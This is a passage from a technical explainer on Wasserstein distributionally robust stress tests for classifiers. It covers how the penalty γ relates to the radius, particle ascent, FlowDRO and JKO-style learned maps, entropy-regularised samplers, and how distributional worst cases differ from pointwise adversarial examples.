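When the score has two peaks, the search can also stop at the lower one. Suppose γ = 5.5 and the input again has a margin of 2.5, now below γ/2, so it should cross the boundary. Its best destination is −2.63, with a score of 0.31, but a program that starts at 2.5 and climbs in small steps stops at 1.48, where the score is only 0.11. At γ = 20, every input with a margin below 10 should cross, but only those with margins below about 3.94 do so when the search climbs from the starting point. The computed distribution is then milder than the true worst case, and a user who looks only at γ will overestimate the test's severity. Starting some searches on the far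 side of the boundary would find the missing destinations in this one-dimensional case, but with thousands of pixels nobody knows where all the peaks are.

Cheng and colleagues designed their method to work above the threshold, and describe what it finds at large γ as a local solution. One of their convergence theorems covers these values of γ by assuming the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the slope of the score can be zero only at a global maximum. They call this assumption somewhat strong. The logistic loss violates the condition whenever γ exceeds 4, for inputs with margins near γ/2, so the theorem does not cover even this simple classifier at large γ unless the data contain no such inputs.

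### How γ corresponds to a radius

Each γ has a radius, the root mean squared distance that T_γ moves the inputs. A larger γ never moves an input less far, as Gao and Kleywegt prove for general distances. Suppose v₁ is best at γ₁ and v₂ is best at a larger γ₂, and let d₁ and d₂ be their distances from x. Since v₁ beats v₂ at γ₁ and v₂ beats v₁ at γ₂, adding the two inequalities gives

$$\left(d_2^2-d_1^2\right)\left(\frac{1}{2\gamma_1}-\frac{1}{2\gamma_2}\right)\ge 0 .$$

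The second factor is positive, so d₂ is at least as large as d₁. A user who wants a given radius can therefore approach it by raising γ when the inputs have moved too little and lowering γ when they have moved too far.

No general table converts γ to a radius δ, because δ depends on both the classifier and the data. At γ = 0.5, the linear loss with |w| = 1 gives a radius of 0.5 for any data, and the forecaster's loss gives 1 for standard normal outcomes. The logistic loss gives 0.024 if every input has a margin of 3 and 0.485 if every input has a margin of −3. During training at a fixed γ, the radius shrinks if the classifier learns to give most inputs a large margin. A fair comparison of two classifiers therefore uses the same δ for both and lets γ differ.

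Some radii have no matching γ. One reason is that the worst-case distribution may lie strictly inside the allowed radius. Xu and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss is then zero at every moved input. Each of these inputs has reached a flat point of the loss, such as a peak, so a larger radius makes no difference nearby.

The other reason is that the radius can jump as γ changes. Suppose the data consist of a single input with margin 2.5 under the logistic loss. As γ passes 5, the radius jumps from 0.72 to 4.28, so no penalised solution has a radius of 2. A map can move the input by exactly 2, to a margin of 0.5, where the loss is 0.474. But the constrained worst case has a higher expected loss, 0.504, because it splits the mass, sending about 19.6% to a margin of −1.78 and the rest to 1.78. This split uses the full allowance of 4 in mean squared distance. The dual formula at γ =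 5 gives the same expected loss, 4/10 + 0.104.

With 1,000 inputs at different margins, one input's jump changes the mean squared distance by about 0.018, so the gaps hardly matter. The gaps disappear if P has a density. Adding |x|²/(2γ) to the envelope ℓ_γ(x) gives a maximum of linear functions of x, which is convex. A convex function has a single slope at every point outside a set of zero volume, and the slope at x determines the destination. Ties between destinations therefore have probability zero, and the radius changes continuously with γ.

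FlowDRO complicates the correspondence because it can build the map from several blocks, each penalised only for how far it moves the previous block's output. For a linear loss, five blocks at γ = 1 produce the same shift as one block at γ = 5. For the logistic loss, a single map at γ = 5 moves inputs with margins below 2.5 across the decision boundary, while five successive maps at γ = 1 move only those with margins below about 1.60. Xu and colleagues say that the block parameters control the radius only indirectly, and they report that equal values, or values that change by a constant factor from block to block, typically work well. The total of the γ values is a poor guide to severity, so the user has to measure how far the finished map moves the data.

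### Setting the radius and finding γ

A user can instead fix the radius and let the program adjust γ. Sul, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge*, do this for a different kind of model, the Schrödinger bridge, which is a random process that carries one distribution to another while staying as close as possible to a given reference process. They train a single process to work from any starting distribution near the expected one, which requires finding the worst starting distribution within a given radius.

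Their Wasserstein version alternates two updates. The program first moves each starting point v_i a small step towards a higher score. It then compares the average squared movement with the allowance and changes the multiplier λ = 1/(2γ):

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda-\zeta\left(\delta^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v_i-x_i\|^2\right),$$

where ζ is a step size. If the points have moved too far, the bracket is negative, λ rises and movement becomes dearer. If they have allowance left, λ falls, though it must never drop below zero.

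In a test on two-dimensional Gaussian data, Sul and colleagues found that the normalised gap between the allowed and actual distances was below 0.005 at every reported epoch from the 25th onwards. The multiplier ended at 3.483 (a γ of about 0.14), close to the theoretical value of 3.496 when the constraint binds. They caution that this does not prove that the whole training procedure converges.

The update to λ cannot settle at a value where the map jumps. With the single input of margin 2.5 and a radius of 2, an exact solver would make λ hover around 0.1, sending the input to 1.78 in some rounds and to −1.78 in others. Because λ stays bounded, the average squared movement over many rounds must approach 4, the squared radius, so the input would spend about a fifth of the rounds on the wrong side. Averaging over rounds therefore recovers the split between the two positions, which no single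 round can represent.

Treating the loss as linear gives a starting value for γ. If g is the root mean square of the loss gradient over ordinary inputs, then δ ≈ γg for small movements, so γ ≈ δ/g. Sul and colleagues derive a similar closed formula for a related distance that also spreads each point out at random. Without the correction for that spreading, their formula reduces to δ/g. The estimate can be well off when the gradient changes as a point moves. For the forecaster, g = 1 and a radius of 0.5 give an estimate of γ = 0.5, but the correct value is 1/3, and γ = 0.5 produces a radius of 1.

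A stress test usually needs more than one value of γ. Each value gives the worst case for its own radius δ, so a sweep over many values shows how the worst-case loss grows with δ, provided the searches succeed. An engineer can then look for the radius at which the loss becomes unacceptable and inspect the samples there, without having to justify one severity in advance.

### Units and symbols

A value of γ from one experiment is of little use in another, because γ has units of squared distance divided by loss. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies squared distances by 65,025, so γ has to grow by the same factor to produce the same pictures. Multiplying the loss by 10 requires dividing γ by 10. Cheng and colleagues (2025) use γ = 8 in their main MNIST runs, but they measure distance between an autoencoder's 32-number latent codes for the digits, so their value is no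 guide to a suitable γ for raw pixels.

The papers also use different letters for the same quantities. Sinha and colleagues write γ for the multiplier itself, so in their work a larger γ penalises movement more. The table converts the other papers' symbols to the δ and γ used here.

| Source | Symbol for the radius | Symbol for the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues (2025) | δ | γ |
| Cheng and colleagues (2026 tutorial) | δ | λ = γ in the theory, γ in the portfolio example |
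| Xu and colleagues | ε = δ | λ = 1/(2γ) in the set-up, λ = 1/γ in a later remark |
| Gao and Kleywegt | θ = δ | λ = 1/(2γ) |
| Sul and colleagues | ε = δ² | λ = 1/(2γ) |
| *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization over 1-Wasserstein and 2-Wasserstein Balls* | ε = δ | λ = 1/(2γ) |

### A portfolio test of four values

In their 2026 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning parameters such as γ by their effect on the task, measured for example by the loss of the resulting decisions on held-out data. Their example is a portfolio of six exchange-traded funds that cover large and small American companies, developed and emerging foreign markets, bonds and gold. The training data are daily returns from 2023 and 2024, and the test data are daily returns from 2025. A generative model learns the distribution of daily returns and produces ordinary scenarios. The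 program then chooses non-negative portfolio weights that add up to 1, while an adversary shifts the scenarios subject to a penalty set by γ.

The loss is a smoothed measure of how far the day's return falls short of a 2% target. Funds of this kind rarely gain 2% in a day, so the portfolio nearly always falls short and the loss is close to linear in the returns. By the first solved case, the adversary should then lower every scenario by about γw, where w is the vector of portfolio weights, and add a net γ|w|²/2 to the objective. The sum of squared weights |w|² is 1 when everything is in one fund and 1/6 when the portfolio is split equally among six funds. So in this example γ mainly rewards diversification, and a large value pushes the portfolio towards equal weights.

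Cheng and colleagues tried γ = 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 and compared the wealth that the resulting portfolios, and one optimised without an adversary, accumulated over the test period. They report that γ = 0.1 performed best of the four values. It also did best in a stress test that subtracted 0.1 percentage points from every fund's daily return.

The stress test adds almost no evidence. Because the weights add up to 1, the subtraction lowers every portfolio's daily return by the same 0.1 percentage points. Over 250 trading days, this removes about 22% of final wealth, but it can change the portfolios' ranking only through small compounding effects. A test that lowered some funds' returns more than others' would have distinguished the portfolios.

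The main comparison uses the same single year to pick 0.1 as the best value of γ and to measure its performance. One fund's good run in 2025 could favour whichever γ happened to give that fund the most weight. The result does show that the effect of γ need not be monotone, since both a smaller and a larger value did worse. Establishing whether 0.1 is a good choice for these funds would require choosing γ on one period and testing it on later ones, preferably several times. The tutorial presents the example as a case study that readers can implement, not as a large-scale benchmark.

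## How is the map learned and used to generate new inputs?

Once γ is set and the classifier is fixed, a program has to find the destination of each input. The simplest method searches from each training input separately. The other methods train a neural network to move inputs, so that the network can also move inputs from outside the training set.

### Moving the training inputs

Each training input x_i has a particle v_i, its current moved position, which starts at x_i. Particle ascent repeats the update

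$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+\eta\left(\nabla\ell(v_i)-\frac{1}{\gamma}(v_i-x_i)\right),$$

where η is a step size. The expression in brackets is the gradient of the score. The first term pushes the particle towards higher loss. The second pulls it back towards x_i, more strongly the farther it has gone. The first step is ordinary gradient ascent, because the particle hasn't moved yet and the pull is zero. The particle comes to rest where the two terms cancel, which is the implicit-step equation again.

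For the forecaster with γ = 1/3 and an outcome of 2, a step size of 0.25 moves the particle from 2 to 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875, halving the remaining distance to 3 each time. With a step size above 1, the particle would overshoot by more than the remaining distance and never settle. Cheng and colleagues (2025) derive a step size of the order of 1/(L + 1/γ), where L again bounds how fast the gradient of the loss changes. The forecaster has L = 1 and 1/γ = 3, which gives 0.25. In a sweep over γ, one estimate of L is enough to calculate a step size for every value.

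Programs often add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Cheng and colleagues found that it sped up convergence on digits. Quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS estimate the curvature of the score from successive gradients, which can improve each step. If the training set is large, the program can move one batch of particles at a time.

The root mean square of the bracketed gradient over all particles indicates whether the search has finished. A value near zero means that the particles have reached flat points of the score, although some may be on lower peaks.

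Moving a new picture this way requires a new search through the classifier.

### Training a flow in blocks

FlowDRO trains a network that can move any input. Xu and colleagues represent the map by a neural ordinary differential equation,

$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt}=f(x(t),t;\varphi),\qquad x(0)=x,\qquad T(x)=x(1),$$

where f is a neural network with parameters φ that returns a velocity for each position and time. An input drifts with these velocities for one unit of time, and T(x) is the place where it ends up.

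Training adjusts φ to maximise the average of ℓ(T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ) over batches of ordinary inputs. By the chain rule, each moved input contributes the vector ∇ℓ(T(x)) − (T(x) − x)/γ to the parameter update. The same vector moves a particle, but here it changes parameters that all inputs share, so improving one input's destination also shifts the destinations of nearby inputs. The classifier under test supplies the whole training signal, so FlowDRO doesn't need a discriminator, the second network that a generative adversarial network trains alongside the generator. Xu and colleagues point out that some flow models for image generation already use the same transport penalty. Those models differ only in the other term of the objective, which rewards turning the data into Gaussian noise rather than raising a classifier's loss.

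For larger shifts, FlowDRO builds the map from K blocks and trains them one after another. The first block starts from the training inputs and uses a parameter γ₁. After training, the program freezes the block, passes every input through it and stores the results. The second block starts from these new positions, uses its own parameter γ₂ and penalizes only movement away from them. Later blocks are trained the same way, and the finished map applies all the blocks in order. Each block is simpler than one large network would be and needs less memory, which leaves room for larger batches and more accurate integration. A user can stop after any block if the shift is large enough.

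Evaluating f takes up most of the computation. The program approximates the solution of the differential equation by dividing the unit of time into S pieces and applying the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method to each, which takes four evaluations of f per piece. One pass of N inputs through K blocks therefore takes about 4SKN evaluations. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used three blocks with three pieces each, which makes 36 evaluations per picture. They trained each block for 15 passes over the data, so the full training takes many times more computation than a single pass.

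Computation grows in proportion to N, as it does for particle ascent. Moving a new picture also takes all 36 evaluations, so the flow is faster than a 15-step particle search only if its network is small enough relative to the classifier.

Chaining blocks also changes the problem. Each block approximates one implicit step, and many blocks with small γ values together follow the differential equation dx/dt = ∇ℓ(x), which has no term pulling an input back to its original position. For the two-coordinate loss from the previous section, (v₁² + 0.1v₂²)/2, the exact penalised map at γ = 0.9 stretches the first coordinate tenfold and the second by about 10%. A long chain of small blocks that stretches the first coordinate tenfold stretches the second by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 26%. Because more of the chain's movement is in a direction that adds little loss, a different distribution at the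 same distance from P would have a higher expected loss. Even perfectly trained blocks therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case expected loss at the distance they reach.

### Fitting a network to particles as they move

Cheng and colleagues separate the search from the network. Particle ascent finds the destinations of the training inputs, and a network T_φ learns to reproduce them. The two run in the same loop:

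1. Take a batch of training inputs and their particles.
2. Move each of these particles one step by particle ascent.
3. Adjust φ to reduce the matching loss on the batch, then return to the first step.

The matching loss for a batch B of m inputs is the mean squared error

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in B}\|T_\varphi(x_i)-v_i\|^2 .$$

Training can begin before the particles settle. The network first fits positions partway to the particles' destinations, then updates its fit as they move. Cheng and colleagues write T_φ(x) = x + R_φ(x) and set the last layer of R_φ to zero, so the untrained map leaves every input where it is, matching the particles' starting positions. The network has only two hidden layers, and training it involves neither the classifier nor a differential equation. Generating a new input takes a single evaluation of the network.

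Squared error is easy to minimise, but it treats equally large errors alike, even though some reduce the score much more than others. If the network is too small to fit every particle, a network of the same size trained directly on the score, as in FlowDRO, could score at least as high on the training inputs. However, direct training is harder to optimise and might not achieve this.

In the MNIST experiments, Cheng and colleagues moved 1,000 training digits over 20,000 batches while updating the classifier. The matching loss fell at about the same pace as the particles' gradient, with no visible delay. Batches of 500 produced almost the same pictures as using all 1,000 digits at once, but batches of 100 produced some visible differences.

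To check that the map extends to new digits, the researchers matched test digits with their nearest training digits and compared how the two changed. The sequences look alike, but they cover only a handful of digits, selected because their pixels changed most, and similarity to a neighbour's path is weak evidence that the map extends to new digits. A numerical test would run particle ascent from each test digit and measure how far the network's output lies from the result.

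### Updates that stay close to the last map

A network trained directly on the score can change a great deal from one update to the next. Suppose several regions have high loss. An update that improves the route to one of them can drag along inputs that were heading for another, and eventually the map may send everything to the same place. Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, add a second penalty to prevent this. In the July 2026 version of the paper, each update chooses the next map T_{k+1} by solving

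$$\max_T\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\ell(T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|T(x)-x\|^2-\frac{1}{2s}\|T(x)-T_k(x)\|^2\right],$$

where T_k is the current map and s controls how far it can change in one update. (The paper writes λ for 1/γ and γ for s.) Updates of this kind are named after Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto, who introduced the scheme in 1998 to study how probability densities evolve, and most papers abbreviate it to JKO.

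The first penalty keeps the map anchored to the original inputs, unlike FlowDRO's later blocks. For the forecaster with γ = 1/3 and s = 1, repeated updates move an outcome from 2 to 2.67, then 2.89, then 2.96, converging on the correct destination of 3. FlowDRO blocks with the same γ would move it to 3, then 4.5, then 6.75. Once the JKO updates stop changing the map, the second penalty is zero and the map solves the original penalised problem.

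Zhu and colleagues tested the extra penalty on points in the plane. One class is a round Gaussian cloud at the origin, and the other consists of 25 small clusters on a 5-by-5 grid with a spacing of 5. The map moves only the points in the round cloud. A good adversary should spread them over several clusters, where the classifier expects the other class. Each of the 10,000 training rounds draws 1,000 fresh points per class, updates the map network with 5, 10 or 15 optimisation steps, and then updates the classifier. The experiment uses γ = 50 and s = 5.

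With the extra penalty, the particles' gradient ended between 0.0050 and 0.0067, depending on the number of steps, compared with 0.010 to 0.049 without it. Points with a gradient of 0.049 were still far from balanced. At γ = 50, the pull on a point is 0.02 for each unit of distance from its start, so a gradient of 0.049 equals the pull on a point that has moved about 2.5 units, half the grid spacing. The gradient with respect to the classifier's parameters also ended lower with the penalty, at 0.085 to 0.107 compared with 0.53 to 1.61.

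Small gradients show that the points have nearly stopped moving, but not that they have stopped in the worst places. The plots are better evidence of this. With five steps per round and the extra penalty, the network moved points towards the surrounding clusters much as direct particle searches did, while the network without the penalty matched those searches less closely.

The paper also proves that the updates converge exponentially fast when γ is small enough for every input to have a single best destination. The proof requires s to exceed 36/(1/γ − ρ), where ρ is the bound on upward curvature from the previous section. At γ = 50 this threshold is at least 1,800, but the experiment uses s = 5. The theorem therefore does not explain the good behaviour in the plane, which is an empirical finding.

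In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, a fixed vision transformer (a type of image network) converts each picture into 768 numbers called features, and both the classifier and the map work on these features. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of computing the worst case: gradient ascent on particles, L-BFGS on particles, a neural map, and L-BFGS started from the neural map's output. They tried γ values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 with five random seeds each, and left out the extra penalty. They judged each method by the robustness of the classifier trained with it, using two tests. In the first, they attacked each feature vector separately with 50 gradient steps, under a distance limit of 0.2 times the average feature vector length. In the second, they used CIFAR-10-C, a set of test pictures with added blur, noise, weather effects and digital distortions.

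The neural map alone was consistently weaker than the two particle methods. Starting L-BFGS from the map's output brought the result within 0.7 percentage points of the particle methods on the attack and made it practically tied with them on CIFAR-10-C at the best values of γ. Zhu and colleagues also found that this reduced the number of L-BFGS iterations and loss evaluations at γ = 1,000. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed near 98%. They conclude that in this setting the maps are most useful as starting points for a particle search.

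That result is notable because the group's papers present learned maps as an alternative to searching, but it is less discouraging for stress tests of a fixed classifier. The neural map received only three updates per round while the classifier kept changing, whereas gradient ascent took 15 steps and L-BFGS up to 100. With a fixed classifier, the map can train as long as needed. The experiment also measures the generated inputs only indirectly, through the classifiers trained on them.

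### Drawing samples from noise

A trained map needs ordinary inputs to work on. A few thousand held-out pictures may be enough for a stress test, but anyone who wants an unlimited supply needs a generative model as well. Xu and colleagues train a second flow, G, that turns Gaussian noise into ordinary inputs. The full sampler then has three steps:

1. Draw a vector z of Gaussian noise.
2. Compute an ordinary input, x = G(z).
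3. Compute the harmful input, T(x).

The two networks have separate jobs, so an engineer can keep G and retrain only T when the classifier changes.

Errors in G carry through to the samples. If the distribution that G produces is a Wasserstein distance e from P, and T moves it by δ, the final distribution may be as far as δ + e from P. The map can also magnify the error. If T multiplies the distance between nearby inputs by at most c, the sampler's output may be up to ce from the distribution that T would produce from genuine inputs. The forecaster's map at γ = 1/3 has c = 1.5. The logistic loss at γ = 3 gave a factor of 4 near its boundary, so flaws in G can have the largest effect on the inputs that matter most to a stress test.

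Zhu and colleagues describe another option, adjusting the generator itself. This method starts from a trained generator G and changes its parameters so that its outputs score higher, with a penalty on the squared distance between the new and old outputs for the same noise. Sampling then takes one pass through one network. But the adjusted generator takes noise as its input, so moving an existing picture requires first finding the noise that produces it.

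Classification adds labels to the procedure, because the harmful direction depends on the right answer. Take a digit that looks halfway between a 4 and a 9. If its label is 4, moving it towards 9 raises the loss, and if its label is 9, moving it towards 4 does. A single map that sees only the picture has to choose one direction for both. The remedy is a separate map T_y for each class y. The objective becomes

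$$\sum_{y}p_y\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_y}\left[\ell_y(T_y(x))-\frac{\|T_y(x)-x\|^2}{2\gamma}\right].$$

Here P_y is the distribution of inputs in class y, p_y is the share of all inputs in that class, and ℓ_y is the loss when y is the correct label. All classes share the same γ but can move by different amounts. A class that the classifier easily confuses with another usually moves farther.

Cheng and colleagues fit all the class maps with one network, which takes the input and a learned vector representing its label. To generate labelled inputs from noise, Xu and colleagues suggest giving each class its own Gaussian distribution in the noise space. The program draws noise from the chosen class's distribution, converts it into an image of that class, and applies the map while keeping the label.

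### Moving codes instead of pixels

In most of the image experiments in these papers, the map moves short numerical codes that represent images. Cheng and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a code and another turns the code back into an image. Training encourages similar codes to decode to similar images. Their codes have 32 numbers for an MNIST digit and 256 for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values. Xu and colleagues use 16 numbers for MNIST and 192 for CIFAR-10.

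Shorter codes leave fewer coordinates to search and allow smaller networks. They also change which images count as close together. Shifting a digit two pixels to the left changes many pixel values but hardly changes what a reader sees, while closing the gap at the top of a 4 changes few pixels and can make it look like a 9. Cheng and colleagues argue that distances between codes are more meaningful than distances between pixels because codes capture higher-level structure. This is plausible, but all their image experiments use codes, so none compares the two directly.

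The decoder also limits what the adversary can produce. Its outputs tend to resemble its training images, which helps keep the samples recognisable. But the adversary can't find failures that depend on details the decoder can't generate, such as sensor noise or fine texture.

Anyone who moves codes has to keep track of whether the classifier being tested reads codes or images. Cheng and colleagues use a small network that reads codes, so their worst cases are worst for that network. Xu and colleagues attack classifiers trained on images, which requires decoding each moved code before computing the loss and passing the gradient back through the decoder. Reconstruction errors may make such a classifier fail on a decoded image even when the code hasn't moved, so the right baseline is its loss on images decoded from unmoved codes. Zhu and colleagues use transformer features without a decoder,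 so nobody can look at the moved inputs, and there may be no image that has those features.

### Inputs with two good destinations

At large γ, the exact map can be discontinuous, sending nearby inputs to places far apart. A flow is continuous and invertible, so it has to send some inputs into the gap between those places. Training can leave very few inputs there, but the flow then needs higher velocities and more integration pieces to stay accurate.

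Matching also has a problem when nearby inputs have very different targets, because a smooth network then minimizes squared error by outputting something near their average. In the tied logistic example at γ = 5, the two destinations, 1.78 and −1.78, average to 0, which is worse than not moving. The matching loss holds the network's output at such a point, whereas training directly on the score pushes its output away, because the score rises on both sides.

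Another group of methods avoids the choice by giving each input a spread of destinations. They add an entropy term to the transport problem, which rewards plans that scatter mass. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the destination of x is then random, with a density proportional to

$$\exp\left\{\frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\ell(v)-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|v-x\|^2\right)\right\}.$$

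The number κ, usually called the temperature, is proportional to the weight on the entropy term. Destinations with high scores are the most likely, and a lower temperature concentrates the draws around them. For the forecaster at γ = 1/3, the destination of x follows a bell curve centred on the earlier answer, 1.5x, with variance κ/2. In the tied logistic example, half the mass goes to each side of the boundary.

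To draw a destination, the program runs particle ascent with noise:

$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\left(\nabla\ell(v)-\frac{1}{\gamma}(v-x)\right)+\sqrt{2\eta\kappa}\,\xi,$$

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. After many small steps, v is approximately a draw from the density above. Xu and Zhu note that with the noise switched off, the update reduces to the search of Sinha and colleagues.

Wang, Gao and Xie had already proposed the entropy-regularised problem in 2021, as Sinkhorn robust optimisation, and solved it through a dual formula. Its worst-case distribution has a density even when P is a finite sample, because every training input becomes a cloud. Xu and colleagues regard the approach as better suited to low-dimensional problems, because its solutions are kernels, or smooth bumps, around points. Noisy ascent needs only gradients and never has to compute the density's normalising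 constant, but it still has difficulty in high dimensions. Near a smooth peak, the average score of the draws falls below the peak by about κ/2 per dimension, which is 16κ for a 32-number code and 392κ for a 784-pixel digit. In pixel space, the temperature therefore has to be very low, or most of the change to a picture will be plain noise.

A low temperature makes it hard for particles to move between peaks. In the tied logistic example, a particle that starts on one side has to cross a dip in the score of about 0.036, and the waiting time grows roughly in proportion to exp(0.036/κ). Lowering the temperature κ from 0.01 to 0.002 makes the wait more than a million times longer. If the search ends sooner, nearly all the particles remain on the side where they started, much as they would with ordinary particle ascent.

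Xu and Zhu propose several other samplers for this reason. One deletes particles in low-scoring places and copies those in high-scoring ones, so mass can shift from one peak to another without crossing the dip. This works only if some particles have already found the better peak. Another replaces the random noise with a repulsion between particles, which keeps them from gathering at one point. A third, based on rejection sampling, works only for smooth losses and fails when γ is fairly large, which is when multiple destinations occur.

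All these samplers are slower than a learned map because they run a new search through the classifier for every draw. A network could reproduce the spread if it received random noise along with each input. But if it is trained with the matching loss, the best fit is again the average of the targets, unless each target is paired with its own noise.

### From the training sample to the distribution

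The convergence theorems cover idealised versions of these programs. Cheng and colleagues let T be any function with a finite mean square and take averages over the true distribution P, so their theorems account for neither the finite training sample nor the network. Zhu and colleagues allow each update to be slightly wrong and show that the errors do not accumulate. However, their error term combines imperfect optimisation, the limits of the network and sampling error, so a user can't work out from the theorem how many inputs or how large a network would keep the error below a given level. Neither paper's results are enough to determine, for example, whether 1,000 digits are enough to learn a map on 32-number codes.

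An engineer can still check a particular map by applying it to held-out inputs and recording each score. For each input, she then runs two particle searches, one from the original input and one from the map's output, and keeps the higher score. If searching raises the score only slightly on average, the map does nearly as well on new inputs as a direct search. If the average gain is large, she can train the map for longer, give it more data, or use it only to start the searches, as Zhu and colleagues did. Both searches may miss higher-scoring inputs, so a small gain doesn't prove that the map has found the worst case.

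## How do these samples differ from ordinary adversarial examples?

An ordinary adversarial example comes from a pointwise attack, which looks for the most harmful change to one input within a fixed distance of it. For an input x, the attack solves

$$\max_{v:\ \|v-x\|\le\delta}\ \ell(v),$$

and every input gets the same limit δ. The usual programs are the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and pulls the input back whenever it passes the limit.

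A distributional attack limits only the average movement. If it moves n inputs x_i to positions v_i, a Wasserstein-2 radius of δ requires

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|v_i-x_i\|^2\le\delta^2 .$$

A distributional attack of size δ may move every input by δ, or leave 99% of them alone and move the rest by 10δ. Even when δ is small, it may therefore alter a few pictures heavily, perhaps so heavily that the original label no longer fits, whereas a pointwise attack with the same δ produces only changes that are hard to see.

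Cheng and colleagues contrast adversarial examples, which are local changes to individual samples, with worst-case distributions, which are global. For a fixed classifier, this contrast is easy to overstate, because the penalised problem also involves a separate search for each input. A pointwise attack limits how far each input can move, using the same maximum distance for all inputs, while a distributional attack applies the same distance penalty to all of them.

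### The pointwise limit as a Wasserstein ball

The Wasserstein-2 distance is one of the Wasserstein-p distances, which average the p-th power of the distance moved and then take the p-th root. A larger p gives more weight to the longest moves, and as p goes to infinity, only the longest move counts. The infinity-Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest d for which some plan turns P into Q without moving any mass farther than d. In the first section's example, where one point moves by 1 and the other by 7, the Wasserstein-2 distance is 5 and the infinity-Wasserstein distance is 7.

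A pointwise attack with limit δ finds the worst case in the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius δ. Staib and Jegelka (2017) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, and they also show on MNIST how a distributional attack approaches a pointwise one as the Wasserstein order p grows. They trained a classifier against a distributional adversary and recorded how far the adversary moved each training image. As they raised p from 2 to 7, the distances clustered around the common limit of 0.1.

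The choice of p is separate from the choice of norm, which measures the distance between two images. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe p as controlling flexibility between images and the norm as controlling flexibility between pixels. The maximum norm measures the largest change to any pixel, so every pixel has the same limit. Under the Euclidean norm, an attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels, much as a Wasserstein-2 attack can concentrate them on a few images.

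Some forms of adversarial training, such as the widely used TRADES, penalise the difference between a classifier's predictions before and after an input moves. A worst-case distribution alone doesn't show where each input came from, so the objective has to include the pairing of old and new positions. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) introduces a new transport cost and new risk functions for this purpose, and recovers the standard training methods as special cases.

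### Why the distributional worst case is at least as bad

For a fixed classifier, Proposition 5.1 of the FlowDRO paper states that the distributional worst case has an expected loss at least as high as that of the pointwise attack with the same δ. The proof takes two lines:

1. The pointwise attack moves each input by at most δ, so its mean squared movement is at most δ² and the moved inputs form a distribution inside the Wasserstein-2 ball.
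2. The distributional worst case has the highest expected loss of all distributions in that ball, including this one.

The result follows from the larger feasible set alone and doesn't depend on any property of flows or neural networks. Staib and Jegelka had already proved it for every p ≥ 1. Xu and colleagues present it as showing that the distributional solution disrupts a classifier more effectively, but it applies only to exact maxima, so a badly trained flow can do less damage than a well-run pointwise attack.

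The proposition also leaves open how large the gap is. For small δ, a formula from Bai and colleagues gives an answer. With Euclidean distance, the worst-case losses are approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell\|\ \text{ (pointwise)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell\|^2}\ \text{ (Wasserstein-2)}.$$

A pointwise attack raises the loss in proportion to the average length of the loss gradient, while a distributional attack raises it in proportion to the root mean square of that length. The two increases are equal only if the gradient has the same length at every input. This is the case for a linear loss, where the distributional worst case moves every input by δ and is identical to the pointwise one.

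The gradient of a classifier's loss usually varies widely in length from input to input, because the loss hardly changes around inputs classified with confidence. Suppose the gradient has length 1 at 10% of the inputs and zero at the rest. Its average length is 0.1 and its root mean square is 0.316, so the distributional attack raises the loss about three times as much as an ordinary attack that moves each input by at most δ. The distributional attack moves the sensitive 10% by 3.16δ each and leaves the others in place.

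### Four inputs near a decision boundary

If the aim is to cause errors, each input's distance from the decision boundary determines the best attack. Suppose four equally likely, correctly classified inputs lie 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 from the boundary, and an input that reaches the boundary counts as an error.

If each input can move by at most 0.5, the two nearest the boundary can cross it, which gives an error of 50%. The other two can't reach the boundary.

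A Wasserstein-2 radius of 0.5 allows a mean squared movement of 0.25, or a total of 1.0 over the four inputs. Flipping the three inputs nearest the boundary uses 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.53 of that total and gives an error of 75%. The remaining 0.47 is too little to flip the fourth input, which needs 0.64. But if an input's probability can be split, 0.47/0.64, or 73%, of the fourth input's probability can move to the boundary, and the error rises to about 93%.

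This is the greedy procedure described earlier, and because the last input may be split, it solves a fractional knapsack problem. Bai and colleagues explain the strength of distributional attacks by the freedom to use less of the budget on images near the boundary and more on images farther away. But movement increases with distance only up to a cut-off, where the budget runs out, and inputs beyond it don't move.

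Splitting matters a great deal with four inputs but very little with thousands, because at most one input has to split. In a test set of 10,000 images, splitting can change the error by at most 0.01 percentage points. Staib and Jegelka give a similar bound for losses with bounded slope, and this bound is also inversely proportional to the number of inputs.

Because a distributional attack can concentrate its movement on some inputs, a classifier that is safe from pointwise attacks may not be safe from a distributional attack with the same radius. If every input lies 0.6 from the boundary, a pointwise attack with a limit of 0.5 causes no errors, but a distributional attack with a radius of 0.5 can move 0.25/0.36, or 69%, of the mass to the boundary. Halving the radius reduces this to 17%, but an attack with any positive radius can still move some mass there as long as some input can reach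 the boundary.

### A worst case for the loss can have fewer errors

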